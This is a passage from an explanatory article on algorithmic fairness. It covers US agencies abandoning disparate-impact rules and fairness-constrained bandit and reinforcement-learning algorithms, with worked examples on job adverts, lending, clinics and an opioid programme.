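The same opinion concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and press employers to take race into account. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and employees would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. In October, the EEOC asked the White House to review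 a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines probably include the 80% rule.

Other federal agencies have abandoned disparate-impact doctrine too. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October, the health department had issued a final rule removing disparate impact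 from its enforcement of Title VI, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

Title VII is still in force. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts, so employees can still sue and ask a judge to apply the older test. The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend that test in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), arguing that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. In late 2026, the doctrine remains part of employment law, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting it.

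Among fair policies, the constitutional objection may apply more strongly to giving men A and women B, which uses each visitor's sex directly, than to giving everyone B. But the site would still be choosing B because of how men and women respond to it, and the Office of Legal Counsel's concern about pressure on employers extends to such choices. An employer who picks a practice for its smaller gap would therefore be wise to record the other reasons for choosing it too.

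## Learning which arms are fair while choosing among them

The rules for limiting unfairness assume that the site already knows how often men and women click under each arm. A new site has to learn this by showing people adverts. When it shows a man arm A, it can record whether he clicks, but not whether he would have clicked as a woman, so it has to infer the difference from other visitors using a causal model.

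Even in the three-arm example, where the gap is simply the difference between men's and women's click rates, showing that an arm is fair can take much longer than finding out how much it earns. If the observed averages come out at their true values, the site needs roughly these numbers of visitors for 95% confidence:

- 350 for each arm to show that A earns more than B;
- 15 men and 15 women to show that A's gap is above 0.10;
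- 1,100 men and 1,100 women to show that B's gap is below 0.10.

B takes so long because its gap is only 0.04 below the threshold. The best fair arm will often be close to the threshold if arms that earn more also tend to have larger gaps.

### Regret against a fair benchmark

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best arm, which here is A. A learner that is fair in every round can do no better than B, so it loses at least 0.07 clicks per round, or 70,000 over a million rounds. More data cannot reduce this loss, because it is the price of fairness. To measure only what a learner loses through ignorance, we have to compare it with the best fair arm. If that arm has mean μ_fair, the regret is

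R(T) = μ_fair · T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

In the example, μ_fair is 0.63, so every use of A contributes −0.07 to the regret. A site that gave A to a thousand visitors would have a regret of −70, which looks like excellent learning but comes from breaking the rule. Some learners in Huh and colleagues' experiments achieved negative regret this way. Regret is therefore a poor measure of learning unless we also know the violation.

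There are two common ways to combine regret and fairness violation. Huh and colleagues add them and call the sum the joint loss. Chen and colleagues use a penalised regret, which counts the reward from an unfair arm as zero.

| Arm used once | Regret | Violation | Joint loss | Penalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

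Joint loss and penalised regret can both mislead. The joint loss weights a point of excess gap the same as a point of lost reward, so an arm that earned 0.75 with a gap of 0.15 would score −0.07 and look better than B. Penalised regret prevents this, but it penalises a gap of 0.11 as much as a gap of 0.90. Looking at regret and violation separately is safer.

### Testing first and choosing afterwards

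Gao and Feng separate learning from use. Their algorithm has a fixed budget for testing, and its only task is to name the best fair arm at the end. It works in phases:

1. Divide the phase's tests among the arms still in contention, so that the least certain estimate is as good as possible.
2. Use each result to improve the estimates for all arms, not only for the one that produced it.
3. Confirm an arm as fair if its estimated gap is inside the threshold by a margin, which is 3/2^l in phase l.
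4. Drop arms that are clearly unfair, and fair arms that clearly earn less than the best fair one.
5. Stop when one arm remains. If the budget runs out with no arm confirmed as fair, report that there is none.

The second step reweights the results. Suppose that, for one kind of user, one algorithm shows a particular advert 50% of the time and another shows it 80% of the time. When the first algorithm shows this advert, the result counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times towards the second algorithm's average. Results from the other adverts count 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times.

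The same method gives counterfactual averages. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women make many searches, and S affects clicks only through searches. People who search a lot click at a rate of 0.5, and everyone else at 0.1, so women average 0.18. Now give each woman who searches a lot a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and every other woman a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The women's average becomes

0.2 × 3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.34,

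which is what they would have averaged as men. The calculation uses no clicks by men at all, but it requires knowing exactly how S affects searches. Gao and Feng assume this knowledge for every variable that S influences directly. Revenue therefore cannot be one of those variables, unless the site already knows how revenue depends on S.

Reweighting can also make estimates erratic, because a single rare visitor with a weight of 50 could dominate an average. The algorithm discards results whose weight exceeds a cut-off, which biases the estimate slightly but makes it much steadier. The cut-off rises with each phase, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate.

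With τ = 0.10 and accurate estimates, the algorithm could confirm C as fair in the fifth phase, when the margin is 0.094, but B only in the seventh, when the margin is 0.023. Eliminating arms for both reasons at once saves tests, because once the site knows that B is fair and earns more than C, it no longer needs to find out whether C is fair. Gao and Feng compared their algorithm with a two-stage method that spends half the budget on finding the fair arms and the rest on finding the best of them. They report that the joint method worked better in tests that included HEPAR-II, a network model of liver disease, and a problem with 30 arms.

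They also prove that the chance of naming the wrong arm falls exponentially as the budget grows, provided a best fair arm exists. If no arm is fair, the chance that the algorithm detects this approaches 1. These guarantees cover only the final choice, not what happens to people during the tests. That may be acceptable for a website running a short trial, but a hospital also has to care about the patients in the trial.

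### Choosing only arms that pass with room to spare

Huang and colleagues try to protect everyone from the first round. Their learner, F-UCB, is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about fairness:

1. Use the causal graph to find a small set of variables that are enough to predict the reward. In their simulated email campaign, these are the send time, the template and how well the advert fits the user.
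2. Average the rewards so far for each combination of these variables.
3. For the current visitor, estimate the expected reward of each arm under each value of S. The difference is the estimated gap.
4. Add a margin for error to each estimated gap, and exclude any arm whose total is above τ.
5. Among the remaining arms, choose the one with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward.

They compared it over 5,000 rounds with the standard upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) and with D-UCB, which uses the causal graph in the same way but skips the fairness test.

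| τ | Unfair choices, UCB | Unfair choices, D-UCB | Unfair choices, F-UCB | Regret, F-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,030 | 3,473 | 0 | 392 |
| 0.2 | 1,383 | 1,818 | 0 | 364 |
| 0.3 | 482 | 739 | 0 | 355 |
| 0.4 | 141 | 234 | 0 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 47 | 0 | 314 |

D-UCB had lower regret than UCB but made more unfair choices at every threshold. We would expect this if many of the best arms are unfair, since a better learner finds them sooner. F-UCB's regret was 78 lower at the loosest threshold than at the strictest. If every row uses the same benchmark, the strictest threshold lowered reward by a modest amount, about 0.016 per round, compared with the loosest.

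A second test, on video recommendations, compared F-UCB with the learner that Huang, Labille and colleagues proposed in 2020, which aims for equal average rewards across groups. Aiming for equal averages again failed to protect individuals, as the older learner made 2,053 unfair choices in 5,000 rounds at τ = 0.1. Its regret was about 250, compared with 361 for F-UCB.

The zeros for F-UCB are hard to reconcile with the algorithm as printed. Chen and colleagues object that the fourth step may leave no arms to choose from in early rounds, unless someone already knows a safe one. The problem is worse than they suggest. With the settings that Huang and colleagues give, the margin in round t is at least

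√(16 ln t / t),

even if every round so far has supplied data on the same combination of variables. In round 5,000 this is 0.165. At τ = 0.1, then, no arm could have passed the test at any time from the second round to the last, even with an estimated gap of zero. It would take about 15,400 rounds for the margin to fall below 0.1. The proof in their appendix uses a margin half as large, but that would still exclude every arm for about 3,200 rounds. The experiment must have used a smaller margin or some fallback rule that the paper does not describe.

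A site that knows one fair arm can get around this problem if it tolerates an average gap up to some limit. Suppose it knows that C has no gap. Showing everyone C would be perfectly safe, but the site would learn nothing about B. If it shows an untested arm to one visitor in ten and C to the rest, the lottery's average gap stays within 0.10 whatever the arm is like, because no gap can exceed 1. At that rate, showing B to 2,200 visitors would take about 22,000 rounds. The site could speed up as evidence came in, because it could show an arm whose gap is certainly below 0.5 to one visitor in five and stay within the same limit.

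### Which benchmark the theorem needs

Huang and colleagues present a proof that F-UCB's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. They define regret against the best policy, whether or not it is fair. This bound and this definition cannot both be right when the best policy is unfair, because a learner that is fair in every round then loses a fixed amount per round.

The proof mixes the benchmark policy with a safe policy and uses the largest share the benchmark can have while the mixture still passes the fairness test. The next step is to show that this share approaches 1 as the estimates improve, which is true if the benchmark is fair. But if the benchmark is A and the safe policy is C, A's share can never exceed 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.40 already reaches the limit of 0.10. The proof therefore supports the theorem only for regret against the best fair policy.

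A smaller mismatch remains. The proof needs lotteries between policies, while the algorithm as described chooses among policies that involve no chance.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Chen and colleagues doubt that a learner can certify any arm as fair before it has collected data, so they allow violations and limit their total. In each round, their learner

1. estimates the unknown weights in the logistic reward formula from all rewards so far, and works out which other weights are also compatible with the data;
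2. picks, from the compatible weights, those that promise the highest reward for the current person;
3. uses these weights to predict each arm's reward and gap, and chooses the arm with the highest value of reward − λ·(gap − τ);
4. adds (ρ/√T)·(gap − τ) to λ, keeping λ between 0 and a cap ρ.

In optimisation theory, this is a primal-dual method, because it improves the choice of arm and the size of the penalty together. The theorem requires ρ to be at least 2/δ, where δ is the Slater margin. In the three-arm example with τ = 0.10, δ is 0.10, so the cap ρ must be at least 20. Over 10,000 rounds with ρ = 20, each use of A adds 0.06 to the penalty λ and each use of B subtracts 0.008. Even with perfect predictions, the learner would begin by unfairly giving A to the first four visitors, because λ starts at zero. That would raise λ to 0.24, past the switching point of 0.206. The next five visitors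 would get B, and then the learner would return to A.

Chen and colleagues prove that regret and violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Tightening the threshold by ε lowers the proven upper bound on violations by ε per round.

Their main experiment used simulated data with 20 candidate actions, τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.14, so the tightened learner aimed for gaps of at most 0.06. An unconstrained logistic learner earned more reward than either constrained version, but it exceeded the threshold so often that its penalised regret grew almost linearly. Both constrained versions had much lower penalised regret.

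It is less clear whether tightening reduced violations. In the published text, Chen and colleagues report that the tightened learner had slightly more violations than the original but lower penalised regret in long runs. In another version, in the US National Science Foundation's repository, they report that the tightened learner's violations were much smaller. Both versions describe the same settings, so one of the statements is probably an error or refers to different runs.

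An additional experiment gives some support to tightening. With τ = 0.16, violations fell as ε increased, until ε reached 0.16. The tightened constraint then required a gap of exactly zero, which no policy could achieve, and violations were high. A designer who doesn't know the Slater margin can therefore increase violations by setting ε too high.

Chen, Tian and Quinn's 2026 paper sets separate limits on direct, indirect and spurious effects, so the learner has to estimate several effects for each arm instead of one total gap. According to Huh and colleagues, the 2026 method also includes rounds of forced exploration and assumes that the data from each arm alone are enough to determine all of the unknown weights. This is a strong assumption, because an arm that shows everyone the same home page, however much they search, provides no information about how searches matter.

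### When the data cannot reveal the gap

Huh and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their proof uses the two environments mentioned earlier, which differ only in one arm's counterfactual reward. The threshold is 1/8. Arm 2 has an expected reward of 1/2 and no gap. Arm 1 has an expected reward of 3/4, and there are two possibilities for the same person with the other value of S:

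- the reward would also be 3/4, so arm 1 is fair and is the best choice;
- the reward would be 1/8, so arm 1 has a gap of 5/8, which exceeds the threshold by 1/2.

The learner sees the same rewards in both cases, so on average it uses arm 1 the same number of times, m. If arm 1 is fair, the learner's regret is (T − m)/4. If arm 1 is unfair, the violations add up to m/2. The larger of these two amounts is smallest when the learner uses arm 1 a third of the time, which makes both equal to T/6. Over a million rounds, any algorithm will therefore have at least about 167,000 in lost reward or in violations in one of the two cases.

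The coverage condition excludes such cases by requiring that choosing arms at random produces data that vary in every direction of the unknown weights. Any combination of weights that affects a counterfactual reward then also affects observed ones. Only the combined data from all arms must vary this way, so the condition is weaker than the one in the 2026 paper. The job-advert example would meet the coverage condition even though no visitor has S = 1 and M = 0, because the other visitors' data are enough to separate the contributions of S and M. Coverage does not help if the reward formula is wrong.

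### Why fairness can be slower to learn than reward

Coverage makes learning possible, but it can still be slow. Huh and colleagues construct a second example with three arms:

- The attractive arm has the highest reward, but may be unfair. Using it gives no information about whether it is.
- The safe arm is certainly fair and has a slightly lower reward. It gives no information either.
- The test arm is fair and has a much lower reward, but its rewards show whether the attractive arm is fair.

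Let α be roughly what is at stake in each round. The learner loses about α whenever it avoids the attractive arm although it is fair, or uses it although it is unfair. The rate at which joint loss must grow then follows from a short calculation, leaving out constants:

1. The test arm's rewards differ between the two possibilities by an amount proportional to α. Telling them apart takes about 1/α² tries.
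2. Each try costs a fixed amount of reward, so finding out costs about 1/α².
3. Not finding out costs about αT.
4. The learner is worst off when these are equal, which happens at α = T^(−1/3). Either way it then loses about T^(2/3).

In an ordinary bandit problem, the second step is different because the learner finds out whether an arm is good by using it. If the arm is only α worse than the best, each try loses only α, and the total loss from finding out is about 1/α. This equals αT when α = 1/√T, so the loss is about √T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. With a loss of T^(2/3), the loss per round still shrinks towards zero, but it is ten times as large over a million rounds, and the ratio keeps growing with T.

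A learner that tests for a fixed number of rounds, m, and then commits faces the same trade-off. Its estimates are wrong by about 1/√m, so it loses up to that much in each later round. The totals below are for a million rounds, with all constants set to 1 and the later loss counted over every round, which overstates it.

| Rounds of testing | Cost of testing | Loss afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
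| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The right amount of testing also depends on how much the data show about rewards and gaps, which the site doesn't know beforehand. Huh and colleagues therefore propose a learner that checks its own uncertainty. It first chooses arms at random. Then, among the arms that might still be fair, it picks the one with the highest possible reward. If its estimates for a visitor are too vague, it returns to random choices until it has doubled its test data. They prove that its regret and its violations both grow roughly with T^(2/3), so no learner can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

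This learner can choose any arm that the data have not shown to be unfair, whereas F-UCB excludes an arm until the data show that it is fair. The learner always has an arm to choose as long as a fair one exists and its estimates are sound, but it will treat some people unfairly while it learns.

The constants matter a great deal in practice. The proven limit for the fixed-length version includes a term of 1,024·T·√(Vℓ/m), where V measures how hard the estimation is and ℓ grows slowly with T. Even with the lowest V in the paper's experiments, this limit exceeds a million after a million rounds, so it guarantees only what is already certain. The experiments used much narrower margins for error than the proof requires. In them, the paper's two methods had fewer violations and lower penalised regret than the other learners tested, including the ones from 2025 and 2026. In one series of tests,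 the data became less informative about counterfactuals while the rewards and the set of fair arms stayed the same. The fixed-length learner's violations increased, which supports the idea that information is the bottleneck.

The T^(2/3) rate is the worst case, and the site in the three-arm example should do better. Men and women both visit it, so every use of A gives some information about A's gap. The slow rate applies when the relevant comparison needs data from people or situations that the arm seldom reaches.

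### A doubtful step in the 2025 proof

The two-arm example also casts doubt on the regret theorem that Chen and colleagues proved in 2025. Their proof first bounds the total error in predicting rewards for people as they are, which works because each reward the learner sees reduces its uncertainty about the features that produced it. The proof then applies the same bound to predictions for the counterfactual features, because both sets of features belong to the same space. But the learner never sees a reward for the counterfactual features, so its uncertainty about them may not shrink at all, as happens in the two-arm example.

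The example still holds if violations are added with their signs, as in the 2025 proof, instead of counting only positive amounts, as Huh and colleagues do, so this difference does not provide a defence. If arm 1 is unfair, each use of arm 2 now subtracts 1/8 from the total, so the violations add up to m/2 − (T − m)/8. The regret if arm 1 is fair is still (T − m)/4. The larger of these two amounts is smallest when m = 3T/7, where it equals T/7, which still grows in proportion to T.

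The 2025 theorem therefore needs an extra assumption about coverage. Its √T rate may well be achievable in some settings that satisfy such an assumption. The T^(2/3) result doesn't settle this, because it concerns worst cases and the stricter count. The simulated data in the 2025 experiments probably did provide coverage, since both values of S were equally common and the other features varied freely, so the good results are not surprising.

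### Who bears the cost of learning

A limit on total regret or total violation does not determine how the losses from learning are divided. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, by Baek and Farias, studies this division for learners that serve several groups. Each group has its own set of available arms, some of which it shares with other groups. A group's regret is what it loses compared with its own best arm, and this definition involves no counterfactual test.

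They prove that minimising total regret can be very unfair. In an invented example that fits their model, a clinic has three drugs and does not know that their cure rates are 40%, 50% and 80%. Patients with kidney disease can take drug 1 or drug 2, and all other patients can take drug 1 or drug 3. Drug 1 is the worst option for everyone, but the clinic has to try it to find out. Taking drug 1 instead of the better option lowers a kidney patient's chance of a cure by 10 percentage points and any other patient's by 40.

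For 10,000 patients, the formulas in Baek and Farias imply that it takes about 457 trials of drug 1 to show that it is worse than drug 2, but only about 24 to show that it is worse than drug 3. The formulas are exact only for very long runs. If the groups share their results, 457 trials are enough for both comparisons. The total loss is lowest if kidney patients undergo all 457, because they lose less from each trial.

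| Arrangement | Regret, kidney patients | Regret, other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 45.7 | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| Lowest total regret | 45.7 | 0 | 45.7 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 44.5 | 4.8 | 49.4 |

Under the second arrangement, the patients with the worse options gain nothing from sharing, while the others learn without giving anything up. Baek and Farias prove that this happens whenever one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's.

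Their remedy comes from bargaining theory. A group's gain is how much sharing reduces its regret compared with learning alone. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the groups' gains, so every group gains if all of them can. In the clinic, the other patients would undergo 12 of the 457 trials, and total regret would be 8% higher than the minimum. Kidney patients would still bear 90% of that regret, because each group's gain is measured against what it would have lost alone, and they would have lost a lot. This solution will not satisfy someone who thinks it unfair that kidney patients have worse options to begin with.

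Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely, and grouped the patients by race and age. The learner that ignored groups distributed the benefits very unequally. The Nash solution balanced them with a small increase in total regret.

Testing for a counterfactual gap raises a similar problem for minorities, even when everyone has the same arms. Suppose women make up a tenth of the site's visitors, and the site needs to test B on about 1,100 people of each sex to check whether it is fair. The quickest way is to give B to every woman until 1,100 have visited. About 9,900 men will have visited by then, and only one in nine of them needs to receive B. Each woman is then nine times as likely as each man to receive an arm that nobody has yet shown to be fair. The site could give B to men and women at the same rate,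 but it would have to test B on about 8,800 more men and would learn almost nothing more about women.

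## Choices that shape later rounds

In a bandit problem, showing someone arm A today has no effect on who arrives tomorrow or on their situation when they do. Many real choices do have such effects. A loan can raise a borrower's credit score or leave them in debt, and a visitor who finds nothing useful on a website may not come back. The usual model for such choices is a Markov decision process, which consists of

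- states, which describe a person's current situation, such as their credit score;
- the arms;
- a reward for each combination of state and arm;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the arm.

In a Markov decision process, earlier history affects what happens next only through the current state. Reinforcement learning means learning a good policy in such a process. The goal is a high total reward, usually with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ for each round of delay. If γ is 0.9 and a round lasts a week, a click next week counts as 0.9 of a click this week.

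### How small gaps add up

Suppose tutoring software chooses a set of exercises each month, and the reward is the pupil's test score, from 0 to 1. One set assumes that pupils have a computer at home. Each month it puts a pupil from a poor family 0.05 further behind the score that the same pupil would have had in a richer family, and 80% of the previous month's gap persists. The gap in month t is then

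G_t = 0.05 + 0.8 · G_(t−1).

The exercises add 0.05 a month, so they pass a monthly test that measures only what they add against τ = 0.10. But the total gap grows from 0.05 to 0.09 to 0.122, exceeding the threshold in the third month, and tends to 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. The software could keep the gap within 0.10 permanently by choosing exercises that add at most 0.02 a month. Alternatively, it could use the exercises that add 0.05 only when the current gap is at most 0.0625, and otherwise choose a set that adds nothing. That would allow them in roughly one month out of three.

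Fairness of action does not prevent this accumulation, since the gap still grows to 0.25 if every pupil gets the same exercises.

A limit on each round can also block a choice that would reduce unfairness later. Suppose the software picks one of two ten-month courses for everybody. On the standard course, richer pupils score 0.70 each month and poorer pupils 0.61. The other course starts with a month of basic computing, which richer pupils already know. Richer pupils score 0.70 and poorer pupils 0.50 in that month, but everyone scores 0.70 from then on.

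| Course | Gap in month 1 | Gap in later months | Total score, richer pupils | Total score, poorer pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Computing first | 0.20 | 0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

With τ = 0.10 in every month, the software has to choose the standard course, even though the other course is better for poorer pupils and no worse for anyone else. The same pupils take part every month, so later months can make up for the first, except for a pupil who changes schools after one month.

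### Who comes back

People who get poor service may leave, and this can reverse the ranking of arms by reward. In the three-arm example, men click at a rate of 0.90 and women at 0.50 under arm A, while under arm B the rates are 0.66 and 0.60. Suppose the site has 1,000 visitors of each sex, and 100 new men and 100 new women arrive every week. Each person has a 90% chance of returning the next week if their click rate is at least 0.60, and a 50% chance otherwise.

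| Week | Women visiting under A | Clicks under A | Clicks under B | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,260 | 140 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,260 | 80 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,100 | 1,260 | −80 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,050 | 1,260 | −290 |
| Long run | 200 | 1,000 | 1,260 | |

B has earned more in total than A by the third week, so over a longer horizon the fair choice also maximises reward. A would still maximise reward only if next week's clicks were worth less than about 52% of this week's.

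But a learner that measures clicks per visitor would reach the opposite conclusion, because the unfair arm, A, raises its own average by driving away the women it serves badly. Once most of them have left, men make up five sixths of the visitors and A averages 0.83 clicks per visitor. For that mix, A's lead over B is 0.18, up from the original 0.07.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) analyses this feedback in general. It uses the same model as above, in which a group's size next round is its current size times the share who stay, plus a constant number of arrivals. A decision-maker who minimises total error gives more weight to the larger group. The smaller group then gets worse decisions, so more of its members leave and it carries even less weight in the next round. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions,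 once a group's share begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking.

Some common fairness constraints do not stop this. Under demographic parity, for example, error rates can still differ between groups, so if people leave because of errors, the group with the higher error rate still shrinks. Requiring equal error rates keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which a decision-maker may not know. They simulated the departures in their tests, even when the features came from real census records, and they studied who stays rather than how much the decision-maker earns.

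A longer horizon can also create a conflict between fairness and reward. Suppose only a quarter of new visitors are men. In a single round, B gets 0.615 clicks per visitor and A gets 0.600, so the fair arm is also the best. Now let each person's chance of returning equal their click rate, with 50 men and 150 women arriving each week. Under A, the site eventually has 500 men and 300 women, who click 600 times a week. Under B, it has 147 men and 375 women, who click 322 times a week. A gets more clicks in the long run because men who get it rarely leave. Whether a longer horizon favours the fair arm therefore depends on how people respond to good and bad service, which the site has to measure.

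### Loans that change the borrower

Choices can also change the people who stay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* with a simple model of lending, in which a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. Suppose, for example, that the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, while the borrower's score rises by 50 points or falls by 100.

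| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +35 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +5 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −10 |

The bank breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying, and borrowers break even at about 67%. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend to people between those two thresholds helps them at the bank's expense. If the constraint makes it lend to people far below 67%, the bank loses money and the disadvantaged group's average score can fall.

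Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers it, as long as the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. But if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, the fairness constraints cause harm in fewer cases. This fits the earlier finding that a constraint can correct for biased records. The model covers one round and assumes that a loan refusal doesn't affect a person's score.

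These results made it harder to assume that a constraint helps the people it is meant to protect. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 review, treats the results as an example of a wider problem, in which predictions change the population they are about.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when the change in the population favours fairness. They start from the policies that offer the best trade-offs on existing data, then compare them again on the populations those policies produce. Their main condition is that lending to people in the disadvantaged group who are at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than refusing them would. When this holds and a policy gives fairness too little weight, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the bank and fairness, and better for one of them.

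A loan at the break-even point costs the bank nothing on average and may produce a better customer. Suppose the bank breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. If they repay, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 86%, which gives that loan an expected profit of 0.30. If they default, it falls to 75% and the bank refuses them next time. The first loan therefore leads to an expected later profit of 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, whereas if the bank refuses the first loan, the person's chance of repaying stays at 80%. Lending slightly below the break-even point loses a little at first, but later profits can cover the loss.

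This condition is enough when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. If fairness means equalising the groups, the bank may also lend less to the advantaged group, so its gains from one group must outweigh its losses from the other. On FICO credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that policies with small fairness weights were indeed worse choices when the bank's costs came only from loans it had made.

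They also warn against measuring the bank's success by accuracy. A borrower who defaults and falls far below the threshold becomes easy to classify, so the bank makes fewer mistakes. A policy can therefore look better for the bank and for fairness while people's finances get worse. These lending results all concern groups, and none shows what would have happened to the same borrower with a different value of S.

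### Counterfactual fairness over many rounds

Applying the counterfactual test to a sequence of choices requires deciding what happens to the past when S changes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, hold past actions fixed. Each week, every option must have the same probability as it would have had if the person had had a different S but the same noise and the same earlier treatments. The person's states still change. In the opioid programme described earlier, a patient's pain reports would have been different every week, and each week's difference would have carried over to the next.

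Holding past actions fixed makes the definition independent of the policy used before. It also makes earlier unfairness part of the person's history. If a patient received fewer calls from counsellors last month because of her ethnicity, the policy need not make up for the missing calls. Wang and colleagues consider a stricter version, in which the choice must be the same for every sequence of treatments the person could have received. This version discards information and so lowers the achievable reward.

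The method estimates the missing states one week at a time. For example, a Hispanic patient might report a pain score of 4 in the first week, when Hispanic patients average 5 and other patients average 6.

1. Her score is 1 below her group's average, so her estimated score as a non-Hispanic patient is 6 − 1 = 5.
2. Suppose that after the treatment she received, the model predicts next week's score as 1.5 plus half of this week's for Hispanic patients, and as 2 plus half of this week's for others. It predicts 3.5 for her.
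3. She actually reports 4, which is 0.5 above the prediction.
4. Her counterfactual score in the second week is therefore 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.

Starting step 4 from her reported score of 4 would give 4.5 and leave out the part of the difference that came from the first week. The policy receives both scores, 4 and 5, and would receive the same pair if her ethnicity were different. For training, the method also replaces each reward with the average reward across the values of S, weighted by each group's share of the population.

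Wang and colleagues prove that if the process works the same way every week, the best policy of this kind needs only the current pair of scores, not the whole history. Standard learning algorithms can therefore find it. *PyCFRL* (2025) presents a software library that carries out the procedure.

The method relies on the strong assumptions that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and what follows, and that noise simply adds to each score, so that a bad week raises the score by the same amount in either group. Errors can also be serious over long horizons. The proven limit on lost reward multiplies the estimation error by factors including 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 when γ is 0.9.

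In their 2026 paper on distribution mapping, Zhang and colleagues drop the additive assumption. They match percentiles every week, given the previous state and treatment. This relies on the weaker assumption described earlier. Suppose pain scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other. A patient in the first group who scores 5 is one standard deviation above average. The additive method gives a counterfactual score of 7, while percentile matching gives 8.

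In simulations where noise was not simply additive, distribution mapping was the fairest method apart from choosing at random. Fairer methods generally earned less reward, as in the single-round problem, but the additive method was both less fair than distribution mapping and earned less.

Both teams also applied their methods to records from the opioid programme, which cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. The table gives results from the 2026 paper. Unfairness is the share of weekly choices that would have been different with the other value of S. The last column gives the reward for the policies tested on ethnicity. The reward is higher when patients report less risky opioid use.

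| Policy | Unfairness, education | Unfairness, ethnicity | Unfairness, sex | Unfairness, age | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses S | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 57.26 |
| Leaves S out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 57.36 |
| Additive method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 57.19 |
| Distribution mapping | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 57.26 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56.92 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving S out. Distribution mapping reduced unfairness further for three attributes but increased it slightly for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the pain scores, in which case correcting for it would mostly add estimation error. In the 2025 paper's own analysis, the additive method was fairer than leaving S out for all four attributes, but by only 0.01 to 0.05.

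The rewards in the last column barely separate good policies from bad ones, because random choice earned nearly as much as the best policy and each policy's reward varied by about 0.7 between repeated runs. They are therefore weak evidence that fairness hardly reduces reward. The unfairness figures are also uncertain, because nobody observed the patients' counterfactual pain scores. The 2026 paper estimated them with its own distribution-mapping procedure, which may favour its method.

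### Separating the causes of long-term unfairness

These methods control the choices, so they do not guarantee that people end up equally well off. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure the outcome instead. They compare the average total improvement in people's qualifications over all rounds, such as the rise in their credit scores, with S set to each value. To find the source of any difference, they compare the bank's policy with two hypothetical ones. Under the first, the bank refuses every loan. Under the second, people move between states as they would under the bank's actual policy, but each round's improvement is counted as if the bank had refused them in that round.

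| Source of improvement (invented figures) | Group s | Group s' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: what each loan adds immediately | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Delayed: loans move people into states where they improve more | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Environment: what would happen without any loans | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

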